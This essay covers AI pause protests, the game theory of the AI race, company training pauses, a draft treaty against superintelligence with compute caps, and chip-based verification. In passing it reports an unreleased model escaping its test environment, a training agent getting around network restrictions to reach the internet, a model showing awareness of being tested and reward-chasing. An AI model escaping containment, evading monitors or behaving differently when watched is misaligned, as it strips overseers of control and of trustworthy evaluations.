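The groups also protest differently. StopAI members have chained themselves to OpenAI's premises. Stop The AI Race invited people to bring their families and dogs, and its supporters' published plans for the July march included a police escort. By then, nonviolence had become a pressing subject for all the groups. On 10 April somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house, and police arrested a 20-year-old man who had reportedly posted 34 messages in PauseAI's public chat over two years. PauseAI condemned the attack "unequivocally", Transformer reported.

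PauseAI is the most interested of the three in building a lasting organization. It argues in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* that a movement needs one clear demand to organize around. Maxime Fournes of PauseAI calls the pause instrumental and writes that the real product is a large body of people who understand catastrophic risk and will support other useful policies, such as an international AI agency or better verification. Stop The AI Race has worked more like a campaign, choosing new targets in response to events.

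Stop The AI Race's November demand suits both StopAI and PauseAI because it does not specify how long the ban would last. StopAI would want no end date, while PauseAI would want a way to lift the ban once researchers could show that superintelligence was safe.

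## Why the protesters say no company or country will stop alone

Supporters of Stop The AI Race believe that a company or country that stopped alone would lose its position and prevent very little, because its rivals would still build the same thing.

If Anthropic stopped training new models tomorrow, customers who wanted the best model would probably move to OpenAI or Google within months. Investors and some of the researchers would follow. A company that Anthropic's staff trust less than their own would still build a more dangerous system, perhaps slightly later. The companies can't easily agree to stop together either, because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. Geoff Penington of OpenAI named antitrust as an obstacle to a coordinated slowdown, in a comment that Mowshowitz reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

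A country has more to lose than a company by stopping alone. Its government would fear losing military power as well as sales, and its economy would suffer. In July, Axios estimated that roughly 40% of the American stock market depended on the AI boom. Congress could end the race between American companies by ordering them all to stop at the same time, but nobody can order both the US and Chinese governments to stop, so they would have to agree to do it.

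### The race as a two-player game

Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps show when this argument holds. In a simple example, two players, either companies or countries, can each stop or race. The payoffs are illustrative, and higher is better. If both stop, each gets 3. If both race, each gets 1. If only one stops, the one who races gets 4 and the one who stops gets 0.

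Without counting the danger, a side whose rival stops gets 4 by racing and 3 by stopping. If its rival races, it gets 1 by racing and 0 by stopping. Racing is better either way, so both race and get 1 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if they both stopped. This is a prisoner's dilemma, the term Axios used for the companies' position.

Now add a catastrophe that costs both players L, whoever causes it. Its probability is 10% if one player races and 15% if both do. Multiplying the probability by L gives the expected cost, which comes off each player's payoff:

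| You | Your rival | Your expected payoff | L = 5 | L = 15 | L = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | Stops | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Race | Stops | 4 − 0.10L | 3.5 | 2.5 | 1 |
| Stop | Races | 0 − 0.10L | −0.5 | −1.5 | −3 |
| Race | Races | 1 − 0.15L | 0.25 | −1.25 | −3.5 |

At L = 5, the players are still in a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets a higher payoff by racing, whether the rival stops (3.5 versus 3) or races (0.25 versus −0.5).

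At L = 15, each player does best by matching its rival. If the rival stops, stopping yields 3 and racing yields 2.5. If the rival races, racing yields −1.25 and stopping yields −1.5. Game theorists call this an assurance game, or a stag hunt. Neither player gains by changing course alone, whether both have stopped or both are racing.

The game changes at L = 10, where the payoff for racing alone falls to 3. Above L = 20, a player should stop even if the rival races, because joining the race would add more expected loss than gain. Doubling the probabilities of catastrophe has the same effect as doubling L. Two governments with the same technology and spies could be playing different games because they disagree about how likely or how bad a catastrophe would be.

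In the game with L = 5, each side would gain 0.5 by cheating while the other kept its word, so a treaty needs a good chance of catching cheats and a penalty larger than 0.5. In the game with L = 15, neither side wants to cheat an honest partner, so a credible agreement is enough.

It doesn't have to be completely credible. If the rival will stop with probability q, stopping has an expected payoff of 3q − 1.5(1 − q) and racing has an expected payoff of 2.5q − 1.25(1 − q), so stopping is better when q is above one third. At L = 12, q must be above two thirds, so players who are less afraid need to be more confident that the rival will stop.

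Both sides do have to see the danger. If Washington puts L at 15 and Beijing puts it at 5, Beijing will race whatever Washington does, and Washington will race too if it knows this.

The answer also depends on how much danger the second racer adds, which is five percentage points in this example. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, considers the two extremes. If two efforts are exactly twice as dangerous as one, an assurance game never arises. As the risk rises, the players go straight from a prisoner's dilemma to a situation in which neither should start, even if the other does. If the second effort adds no danger, because the technology will either destroy everyone or it won't, however many efforts there are, a high enough risk always produces an assurance game, and stopping alone is never worthwhile, however high the risk.

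Conitzer compares that second case to neighbors who both like candles and share a house that may be extremely flammable. If one of them lights candles, the other might as well, because if the house is that flammable, it will burn down anyway. He finds it absurd that both would end up lighting candles, since the natural default is for neither to light any. His best explanation is habit. Small candles never did any harm, and by the time only large ones were on sale, each neighbor expected the other to keep lighting candles.

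### What the published models add

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the classic model of the race, in which *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so a less capable team can win by skimping on safety. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team succeeds, where *e* measures the enmity between them.

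Suppose nobody knows how capable any team is. A team that cuts its safety level *s* by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning rather than losing is worth *s* × *e*. The team wins with probability 1/*n*, and if it does, the cut adds ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when *se*/μ = 1/*n*, so each team chooses *s* = μ/(*en*), or full safety (*s* = 1) if μ/(*en*) is more than 1.

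In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the chance of disaster is 50% with two teams, full enmity and μ = 1. With five teams, it rises to 80%. With two teams and half the enmity, it falls to zero. They therefore recommended building trust, merging teams and making agreements to keep safety above the level that competition would produce.

Their model supports the protesters' view that sensible individual choices can add up to a terrible result. But at full enmity, it values both the worst disaster and losing to the enemy at 0, so it leaves out what the protesters fear most, a disaster far worse than defeat.

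*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose to pause or to race with a 15% risk of catastrophe. If the states fear a catastrophe less than a rival's victory, both race. If they fear it enough, both pause without needing any assurance. In the "trust" zone between these cases, both would rather pause together, but each worries that the other will race. This is the same pattern as in the worked example, and the paper concludes that a moratorium can be in a state's own interest.

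They also cover unequal players, which the worked example does not. A country with a comfortable lead may pause while the one behind sees its chance and races. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers some experimental support for this worry. China, as the country behind, may be harder to persuade.

Roussel and colleagues concede that the room for a moratorium currently looks limited, but argue it is growing as more people take the risk seriously. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. Polls of Americans are also weak evidence of what Xi's government believes.

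*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) comes to nearly the opposite conclusion. In its model, the winner takes almost everything, and raising the shared risk widens the range of conditions in which players race toward an outcome they expect to be bad. The incentive to race therefore depends heavily on how much a country would lose by coming second. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that the winner would gain a decisive advantage, and if that is right, the case for a treaty is much stronger.

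*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), models the race as a continuing process in which two profit-seeking companies can change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and the danger grows as the leading company gets further ahead of it. When the risk is low, the companies race. At moderate risk they may either race or hold back, and at high risk only holding back is stable. The companies can hold back without any government involvement, even though they would lose only their profits in a disaster.

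The two papers seem to disagree about secrecy. Armstrong and colleagues (2013) found that teams take more risks when they know how close their rivals are. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) found that hidden progress makes restraint harder, because a company can build a large lead before its rival responds. The results probably differ because teams in the 2013 paper choose once, while companies in the 2026 paper can react to each other. A treaty between governments that watch each other for years looks more like the 2026 case, so openness would probably help it.

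### What the companies actually did

*Pacing the Frontier*, a staff letter launched on 28 July 2026 with 1,134 signatures, showed that people building AI shared the protesters' argument. It said every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. The letter asked for help developing the tools for a slowdown, in case AI research automated itself faster than people could understand or control, but it did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

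OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, but a larger share of Anthropic's staff signed it. Mowshowitz quotes a count from the first evening that lists 546 signers at Anthropic (9.8% of its employees), 350 at OpenAI (3.3%) and 199 at Google (1.9%). He noted that xAI was conspicuously missing. Nate Soares, who had spoken at the March protest, thought the wording was far too mild. He argued that if engineers disagreed over whether a bridge had a small or a very large chance of collapsing, somebody would close it immediately.

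The letter is good evidence that people inside the companies feel the pressure, but weaker evidence that they can't resist it, because people who would rather not stop have a motive to believe that nobody can stop alone. The companies' own pauses are better evidence of whether they can resist it.

On 18 August, OpenAI said it was pausing frontier training and moving resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its test environment (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). By early September it was training a stronger model and had released Astra. At a staff meeting later that month, Altman discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with rival laboratories, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026).

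The September pause was broader. On 20 September, an agent that OpenAI was training got around its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot on the internet. OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes. According to the Chinese newspaper 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), the company stopped training and evaluating its newest models but kept ChatGPT running, and it said more temporary pauses were possible. OpenAI promised to resume only once it was confident in additional safeguards. Beaumont's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) reports that the company also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, that "didn't quite meet the bar". OpenAI later said the pause had ended on 1 October.

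Both of these pauses followed OpenAI's own accidents. A company has selfish reasons to fix a leak, since another break-in could drive away customers and bring lawsuits. Anthropic's delay is a better test of the race argument because no accident prompted it. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks to allow time to improve security and alignment. He also wrote that stopping or pausing AI development altogether was "both infeasible and undesirable", Ortutay reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). He said he might extend the delay if safety progress fell short by January, CyberScoop reported in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026).

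The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that favors an international slowdown, estimated that the six-week delay would set back dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, explains that the effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay. He thinks the estimate, which comes from a model of future AI progress, is slightly too low.

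Anthropic will experiment with waiting 14 days before it uses a new frontier model for AI research, a less noticeable step that could matter more. Lifland estimates that keeping to this wait throughout the period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both slowed down while their rivals continued, so the strongest version of the race argument, that a company can't do this at all, is wrong. But they slowed down for only days or weeks, kept much of their other work going, and gave up little of their competitive position. Neither did what the protesters want everyone to do, and nothing in their conduct suggests that either would do it alone.

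### Objections to a slowdown

The most common objection is that China would not wait. The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if American laboratories slowed down, The Next Web reported. The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, warned that a moratorium in the United States alone would hand China an enormous advantage. It pointed to Alibaba's chief executive, who had announced a plan for superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion. The protesters can accept these arguments against stopping alone because they are asking for a treaty.

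A harder objection to answer is that China would sign and then use the pause to catch up. One reader of Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten argued that China could spend a pause building chip factories, so that the American lead would have shrunk by the time anyone caught it cheating. Another reader, who supported a pause, replied that China has more reason to agree now, while it is behind, than it will in two years. Both may be right, because a freeze is worth most to the side that is catching up, which makes China more likely to sign and the United States more reluctant. Limiting chip production as well would help with this problem but give the two governments much more to negotiate.

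The same supporter said that no credible voice was calling for a unilateral pause. Lifland is close to a counterexample. He wants an immediate pause in AI research to buy time and show Beijing that the United States is serious, followed by an all-out attempt at a deal. If that failed, research would resume as slowly as possible without losing to China. This could make sense in the assurance game, because a pause that set the United States back might convince a doubtful rival that its offer to stop is sincere, but in the prisoner's dilemma the rival would take the lead.

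Sinofsky objects that the companies could just stop. The usual reply is that stopping alone gives the worst payoff, but that holds only if the feared loss is moderate. In the worked example, anyone who puts the loss (L) above 20 should stop whatever the others do. Hubinger, the Anthropic researcher who warned of extinction, presumably puts the loss very high, but he has stayed at the company.

He could defend this if Anthropic's presence adds no danger, or even reduces it because a careful company at the frontier makes the whole race safer. In that case, no level of fear would be a reason to leave. Many people at Anthropic seem to believe something like this, but it is much harder to check than the claim that rivals would carry on. Even a careful company gives its competitors another reason to hurry.

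Other critics think a slowdown would protect the companies already in front. Their suspicion is reasonable, especially since Anthropic raised $81 billion on the stock market eleven days before Amodei called for compulsory testing. A company that rich can afford auditors, and a new one may not be able to. But the effect depends on how the slowdown is designed. Expensive licenses would favor the leaders, while a ceiling on capability would favor their rivals, at least at first, because the leaders would have to wait at the ceiling while the others caught up. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, when companies hold back, the leader pauses and the follower keeps racing until they are level.

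By Amodei's own figures, the country in the lead has little time to slow down without a treaty. He wrote that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, in a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). The last objection is that if the United States is six months ahead, it could use some of that time for safety and still come first. But a six-week halt by every American company would use up almost a quarter of that lead.

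Whether that is enough depends on how long it would take to make superintelligence safe. Amodei believes companies can build AI safely and wants rules that would slow them down while they learn how. Lifland thinks reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slowdown, far longer than any US lead, and so would probably require a deal with China.

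## What a treaty against superintelligence would contain

Stop The AI Race does not appear to have published a treaty text. Its one-sentence November demand leaves open how to recognize a forbidden model, what would happen to a country that built one, and when the ban would end. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the Berkeley nonprofit that Nate Soares leads, has given the fullest answers so far.

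Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty of fifteen articles in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* and explained their main choices. They describe their numbers as guesses and expect governments to negotiate their own.

### The draft agreement

The United States and China would lead a coalition open to every other country. At first, the two would be the only members of its Executive Council, which could adopt a change only if both agreed. A technical body would track chips and review training runs day to day, and either government could veto its decisions. Scher and colleagues expect most other countries to join, partly in return for access to AI infrastructure, and propose sanctions against some of the rest. Because Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips but has a disputed status, they suggest that it declare itself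 bound by the agreement, as it has done with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

The draft defines superintelligence as an AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could apply that test to a model that does not exist yet, so the definition does little of the work. Instead, anyone who breaks the limits on training without permission counts as trying to build superintelligence, whatever they intended. The limits depend on training compute:

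| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No report or permission needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Developer hands over code and data in advance; US and Chinese inspectors must both approve |
| Above 10²⁴ operations | Banned |
| More than 10²³ operations of further training on a model that predates the agreement | Banned |

China and the United States could therefore each block a training run in the other country. Developers of models in the middle band could use only techniques on an approved list. The technical body could make exceptions for safe uses such as medicine and self-driving cars, even above 10²⁴.

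By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ operations. People could keep using these models, partly because many have public weights. The limit on further training is meant to stop their owners from making them much more capable. ChatGPT would keep working, but OpenAI could not train a successor to the model behind it.

Limits on chips would help enforce the limits on training. Each country would have 120 days to move every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips into a declared facility, where inspectors could monitor it. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. At full capacity, they perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so 10²² operations would take about a week, 10²³ ten weeks and 10²⁴ two years, and in practice perhaps twice as long. Someone with one small, unmonitored cluster would struggle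 to train a forbidden model from scratch, but could break the limit on retraining an existing model within months.

The draft also bans research that would make general AI more capable or make the agreement harder to verify. It exempts AI for specific, safe applications. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the restricted research.

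Members would refuse to sell AI chips and chipmaking equipment to countries outside the agreement. If any country kept working toward superintelligence, the others would first use diplomacy and sanctions. As a last resort, they could use cyberattacks or military action, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026).

The ban might last for decades. Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions for lifting it, including a field of alignment research with years of proven success, broad agreement that its methods work, and a single development project under global monitoring. They concede that governments are not ready to sign such a treaty and propose starting with transparency and confidence-building measures.

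### Where to draw the line

In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher and colleagues (2025) would rather limit what a model can do than how much computing goes into it. But nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so they conclude that countries should stop well before the point where they expect danger. A cap of 10²⁴ operations leaves a sensible margin if danger actually begins just above 10²⁵, but if it begins at 10²⁹, the world would give up a great deal of useful AI for very little safety.

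Compute is a practical measure because a developer can estimate it before a training run starts and inspectors can compare the estimate with the number of chips. But it is a poor guide to capability. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations each. California's and New York's AI safety laws use that number to decide which models count as frontier models, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. MIRI's cap is a hundred times lower and would probably have caught most of those models.

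Tests of a finished model more directly measure what the protesters fear. An evaluator can check whether the model can hack a bank, automate AI research or evade the software that monitors it. But by then somebody could already steal the model or lose control of it. A capable model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently. In a comparison of four recent Claude models, Fable 5.2 had the best alignment score but also showed the most awareness of being tested, which makes its score harder to trust.

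OpenAI has proposed a third yardstick, called perplexity. During pretraining, a language model repeatedly predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Perplexity measures how well it does this on text it has not seen. The model's loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to each correct token, and its perplexity is e raised to that loss. A model that gives every correct token a probability of ¼ has a loss of 1.39 and a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Better models have lower loss and perplexity.

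On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, proposed using perplexity to compare developers and set shared safety standards. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) included OpenAI's own measurements of loss on its internal source code. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, according to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026). It was 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.732 for an unreleased model from November.

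*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Pachocki as expecting further "transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, though he does not know what they will be. OpenAI is already close to that range, and another improvement as large as the last one, from Astra to the unreleased model, would bring its loss to 0.703. Pachocki wants developers to agree on a limit and not cross it until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a replacement for reading a model's chain of thought.

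Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They called for evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people. They also called for developers to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit.

The main advantage of a perplexity limit in a treaty is that it would still constrain models as training methods improved. A company that found a way to reach the same loss with a tenth of the computing could train a much better model under a compute cap, but not under a perplexity limit.

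Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit.

One is that it ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a developer rewards a model for solving problems and behaving well. Kaplan showed this with OpenAI's own models, scoring them on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index:

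| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was considerably more capable. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses, yet their scores rose from 130 to 140.5. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that OpenAI's pretraining barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Perplexity would therefore have reflected hardly any of the progress in between, and a limit based on it would have missed that progress.

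The second drawback is that companies could game a limit on perplexity. Customers do not pay for a low loss, so a developer could make its loss look worse at almost no cost. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example. A model that never produced the letter Z could still be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it would assign zero probability to some correct tokens. Auditors would spot that trick but might miss subtler ones.

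Kaplan's third objection is that limiting only pretraining would push companies toward heavier reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be more dangerous. Flawed rewards can teach a model to chase scores. Anthropic compared four models that went through later training together and found that those with stronger pretraining misbehaved less, with misbehavior scores falling from 3.19 for the smallest to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan called this preliminary, partly because of the test awareness already mentioned. OpenAI, however, has a reason to worry about stronger pretraining, since it found that models with lower loss can do more without writing down their reasoning.

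Companies' loss figures are also hard to compare. Fable 5.2 has a loss of 0.237 and Astra has 0.761, but each company uses its own data and units, as *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) explains. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could easily solve this by building one set of test text for everyone. They support a perplexity limit as better than nothing, but suspect that today's pretrained models may already be good enough for reinforcement learning alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher.

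Kaplan would track loss alongside a general capability score, tests of whether a model can evade its monitors, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, also thinks that AI's share of the work of building new models deserves at least as much attention as performance. These proposals are for companies, which can let an auditor test an unreleased model more easily than two rival governments could. The governments could set the legal limit in computing operations, which they can apply before a training run begins, and use the other measures to decide when to lower it.

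### How a compute cap ages

They would have to lower it often, because better algorithms and data let developers get more from the same number of operations. If efficiency improves by a factor of *g* each year, then after *t* years a run of 10²⁴ operations achieves what once took 10²⁴ × *gᵗ*. To hold capability steady, the cap would have to fall to 10²⁴ ÷ *gᵗ*. Scher and colleagues use a historical rate of threefold a year, but progress may now be faster, so the table also shows sixfold:

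| Years | What a 10²⁴ run achieves, at 3× | At 6× | Cap that holds capability steady, at 3× | At 6× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 × 10²⁴ | 6 × 10²⁴ | 3.3 × 10²³ | 1.7 × 10²³ |
| 2 | 9 × 10²⁴ | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²³ | 2.8 × 10²² |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.2 × 10²⁶ | 3.7 × 10²² | 4.6 × 10²¹ |

At sixfold a year, a fixed cap would allow 36 times as much effective computing after two years. If governments kept lowering the cap, by the third year the ban would cover runs of less than 10²² operations, which do not even need a report under the draft's original rules. The cluster limit of 16 H100s would also have to shrink, to less than half of one chip after two years, so inspectors would need to find individual processors. Scher and colleagues warn that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. This is their main reason for restricting research, since a treaty that controlled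 only chips would last a few years at most.

Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, cut the computing needed for the same performance by a factor of 7.2. A similar discovery today could make a cap on computing outdated before the two governments could meet to revise it.

The draft treaty's computing cap is already out of date. It was set slightly below the computing used for models near the frontier in August 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3, which took 3 × 10²⁴ operations. By December 2026, 16 months later, a run at the cap would match 4.3 × 10²⁴ operations at the threefold rate and 1.1 × 10²⁵ at the sixfold rate, both above DeepSeek-V3's total. People have used DeepSeek-V3 for nearly two years without a catastrophe, so this is not alarming in itself, but a government that adopted the draft now should not copy its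 numbers.

Some evidence suggests that a low cap would age more slowly than these rates imply. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. An invention that makes a frontier run four times as efficient might barely help one at 10²⁰ operations. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, compared published training methods and data from 2019 to 2025 in experiments with up to 10¹⁹ operations. Better data had made training 12 times as efficient, and better models had made it 3.7 times as efficient. If those gains multiply, training became about 44 times as efficient in six years, or slightly less than a doubling each year. But even the largest run was 100,000 times smaller than MIRI's cap, and the experiments left out reinforcement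 learning and companies' secret methods.

If data matters that much, a ban on new algorithms alone would not stop most of the progress. The draft addresses this by also controlling methods for selecting and generating data. That makes the ban more effective but extends it to work that looks much less like AI research, such as cleaning up a large collection of web pages.

The procedure for revising the cap is weaker. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could lower it immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both the United States and China approved it. A government that wanted more capable AI could withhold approval, and the old cap would allow more capable systems each year. One solution would be to write an automatic yearly reduction into the treaty and require both governments to agree before suspending it.

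### Narrower treaties

Governments could instead leave training unrestricted and ban particular uses, such as letting an AI launch nuclear weapons or help someone make a biological weapon. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, a public appeal launched in September 2025, urged governments to agree on such bans by the end of 2026. The protocol on blinding laser weapons set a precedent by banning weapons designed to blind people permanently while allowing other lasers. A treaty like this would place little burden on AI companies and could address the protesters' fear of a robot war.

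A list of forbidden uses would do much less about loss of control. Scher and colleagues note that the laser protocol does not try to prevent anyone from accidentally building such a weapon. A company that loses control of a superintelligence has not chosen to use it for anything, so the list would apply too late. Red lines would work better against loss of control if they also covered development, for instance by forbidding AI systems to build their successors without human oversight.

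Another option is to slow development without halting it. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies keep their chips but use fewer of them to make models more capable. In one example, the share of a company's computing used for this work falls from 66% to 20%, while 51% goes to serving customers. If progress depended only on computing, it would slow to about a third of its former speed. The actual slowdown would probably be smaller, because researchers would drop their least promising experiments first.

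Companies might accept this more readily than a ban, since they could keep selling their products and nobody would have to decide which model is too capable. But any slowdown can build up the potential for faster progress later, which Larsen and colleagues call an overhang. A company that had moved chips to customer service could quickly move them back, and one that had kept inventing better methods under a perplexity limit could use them all once the limit ended. Larsen and colleagues still think a slowdown is usually worthwhile, because the time gained can outweigh the faster progress afterward.

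OpenAI's plan for successive limits is also a slowdown. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Altman wants limits that can rise as safety measures improve and people's own abilities grow. *People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026) dismissed this as "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". That is too harsh if the conditions for each step are demanding, but OpenAI has not yet said what they would be. MIRI's draft also lets development resume one day, but MIRI would first stop below today's frontier and wait, possibly for decades, while OpenAI would keep building smarter models.

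Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* instead proposes that countries build AGI together. It models the project on Intelsat, the organization that countries set up in the 1960s to run communications satellites. The project would have a monopoly on developing AGI, in law or in practice, and its rules would make it harder for the leading country to become a dictatorship. This would address countries' fear of coming second in the race to AGI. It would not satisfy StopAI, and the project could still lose control of the AGI it built.

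A cap on compute was also the main provision of an earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, which Andrea Miotti helped to write. The idea is older than the protests, but MIRI's version covers the measures needed to support a cap in much more detail.

### Objections to the MIRI draft

Some critics say the draft has no exit plan. It lists conditions for ending the ban but does not say how anyone would show that they had been met. Researchers might also need to train stronger models to prove that their safety methods work on them, which the ban forbids. Defenders reply that the treaty creates a body that can judge the evidence once it exists, and that more precise criteria today would be guesswork. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, argued that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume and that nobody is likely to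 find out soon. If he is right, a detailed exit plan would not shorten the ban by much.

The US and Chinese governments would both have to agree to lift the treaty's restrictions, so either could keep them in place indefinitely. A country that had fallen behind in AI might refuse to lift them for reasons unrelated to safety.

Another objection concerns the limits on research. Scher and colleagues accept that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but argue that it is needed here because caps on training weaken as algorithms improve. They also point out that governments already restrict some nuclear research. But a nuclear weapon also requires scarce uranium or plutonium, while a better training algorithm may require only a good idea that fits on a few pages. Enforcing the ban would mean interviewing scientists, encouraging whistleblowers and tracking what thousands of people work on,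 which an authoritarian government could easily abuse. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, because it could leave between one and ten people in control of a superintelligence. That is a strong reply for readers who expect superintelligence soon, but it will not persuade those who think it is decades away, since they would be accepting surveillance now to prevent a distant concentration of power.

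The provisions on non-members are the hardest to defend politically. A country that never signed could face sanctions and eventually an attack on its data centers, even though it had broken no promise. Scher and colleagues argue that a treaty without global enforcement would only delay the danger. They estimate that the next closest country might catch up within a couple of years of a US–China halt. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and acquired nuclear weapons, and North Korea joined, withdrew and acquired them too. Scher and colleagues think the world could not survive even one superintelligence, although it has survived these four countries getting nuclear weapons.

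Their argument depends heavily on how likely a catastrophe is. At the 10% chance of extinction they use, even a dangerous confrontation may look like the smaller risk. A government that put the chance at 0.1% would probably be more afraid of bombing a data center in a nuclear-armed country. The draft leaves some room for this disagreement. Members must assist reasonable measures against a violator or at least not obstruct them, so a reluctant member could stand aside.

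The authors also admit that their plan would give up the American lead in AI and impose costs on industry and financial markets. They think a treaty would probably have been enough with the technology of 2025, but could become inadequate if governments waited. They acknowledge that it might fail even after everyone signed, if leaders suspected a secret project elsewhere and had to choose between keeping the ban and building superintelligence themselves.

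## How compliance with a treaty could be checked

A treaty against superintelligence would need a verification system so that each party could check that the others were complying. Inspectors would have to confirm that known computers are doing only what their owners say, and find any computers that nobody has declared. A party trying to cheat would exploit whichever check was weaker, so *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats a verification system as only about as reliable as its weakest part.

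### Why inspectors would count chips

Training a frontier model takes data, algorithms and chips. Data and algorithms can be copied onto a disk, but chips have to be manufactured, shipped, powered and cooled, and inspectors can count them. Electricity is also easy to measure, but it has so many other uses that high consumption is only weak evidence of training.

Few companies can make the most advanced chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes several bottlenecks in the supply chain. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all the advanced processors and dominates the packaging that joins them to memory. Three firms make the high-bandwidth memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Scher guessed in 2025 that about three factories in the world made all the core processors for AI chips, though he said this was hard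 to check. China is building its own supply chain, so inspectors would need access to factories there as well as in Taiwan.

The chips also use a lot of power. One H100 draws 700 watts, about as much as an average American home, and a site with 10,000 of them needs around 10 megawatts day and night.

### How many chips it takes to break the limit

MIRI's draft treaty bans training above 10²⁴ operations. A chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, about 40% of an H100's maximum, would take 10²⁴ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10⁹ seconds, or about 29,000 days, to reach that level. A thousand such chips could share the work and finish in about 29 days, for the same total of 29,000 chip-days.

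| Chips | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Power | What an outsider could see |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3 days | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual on a building of that size |
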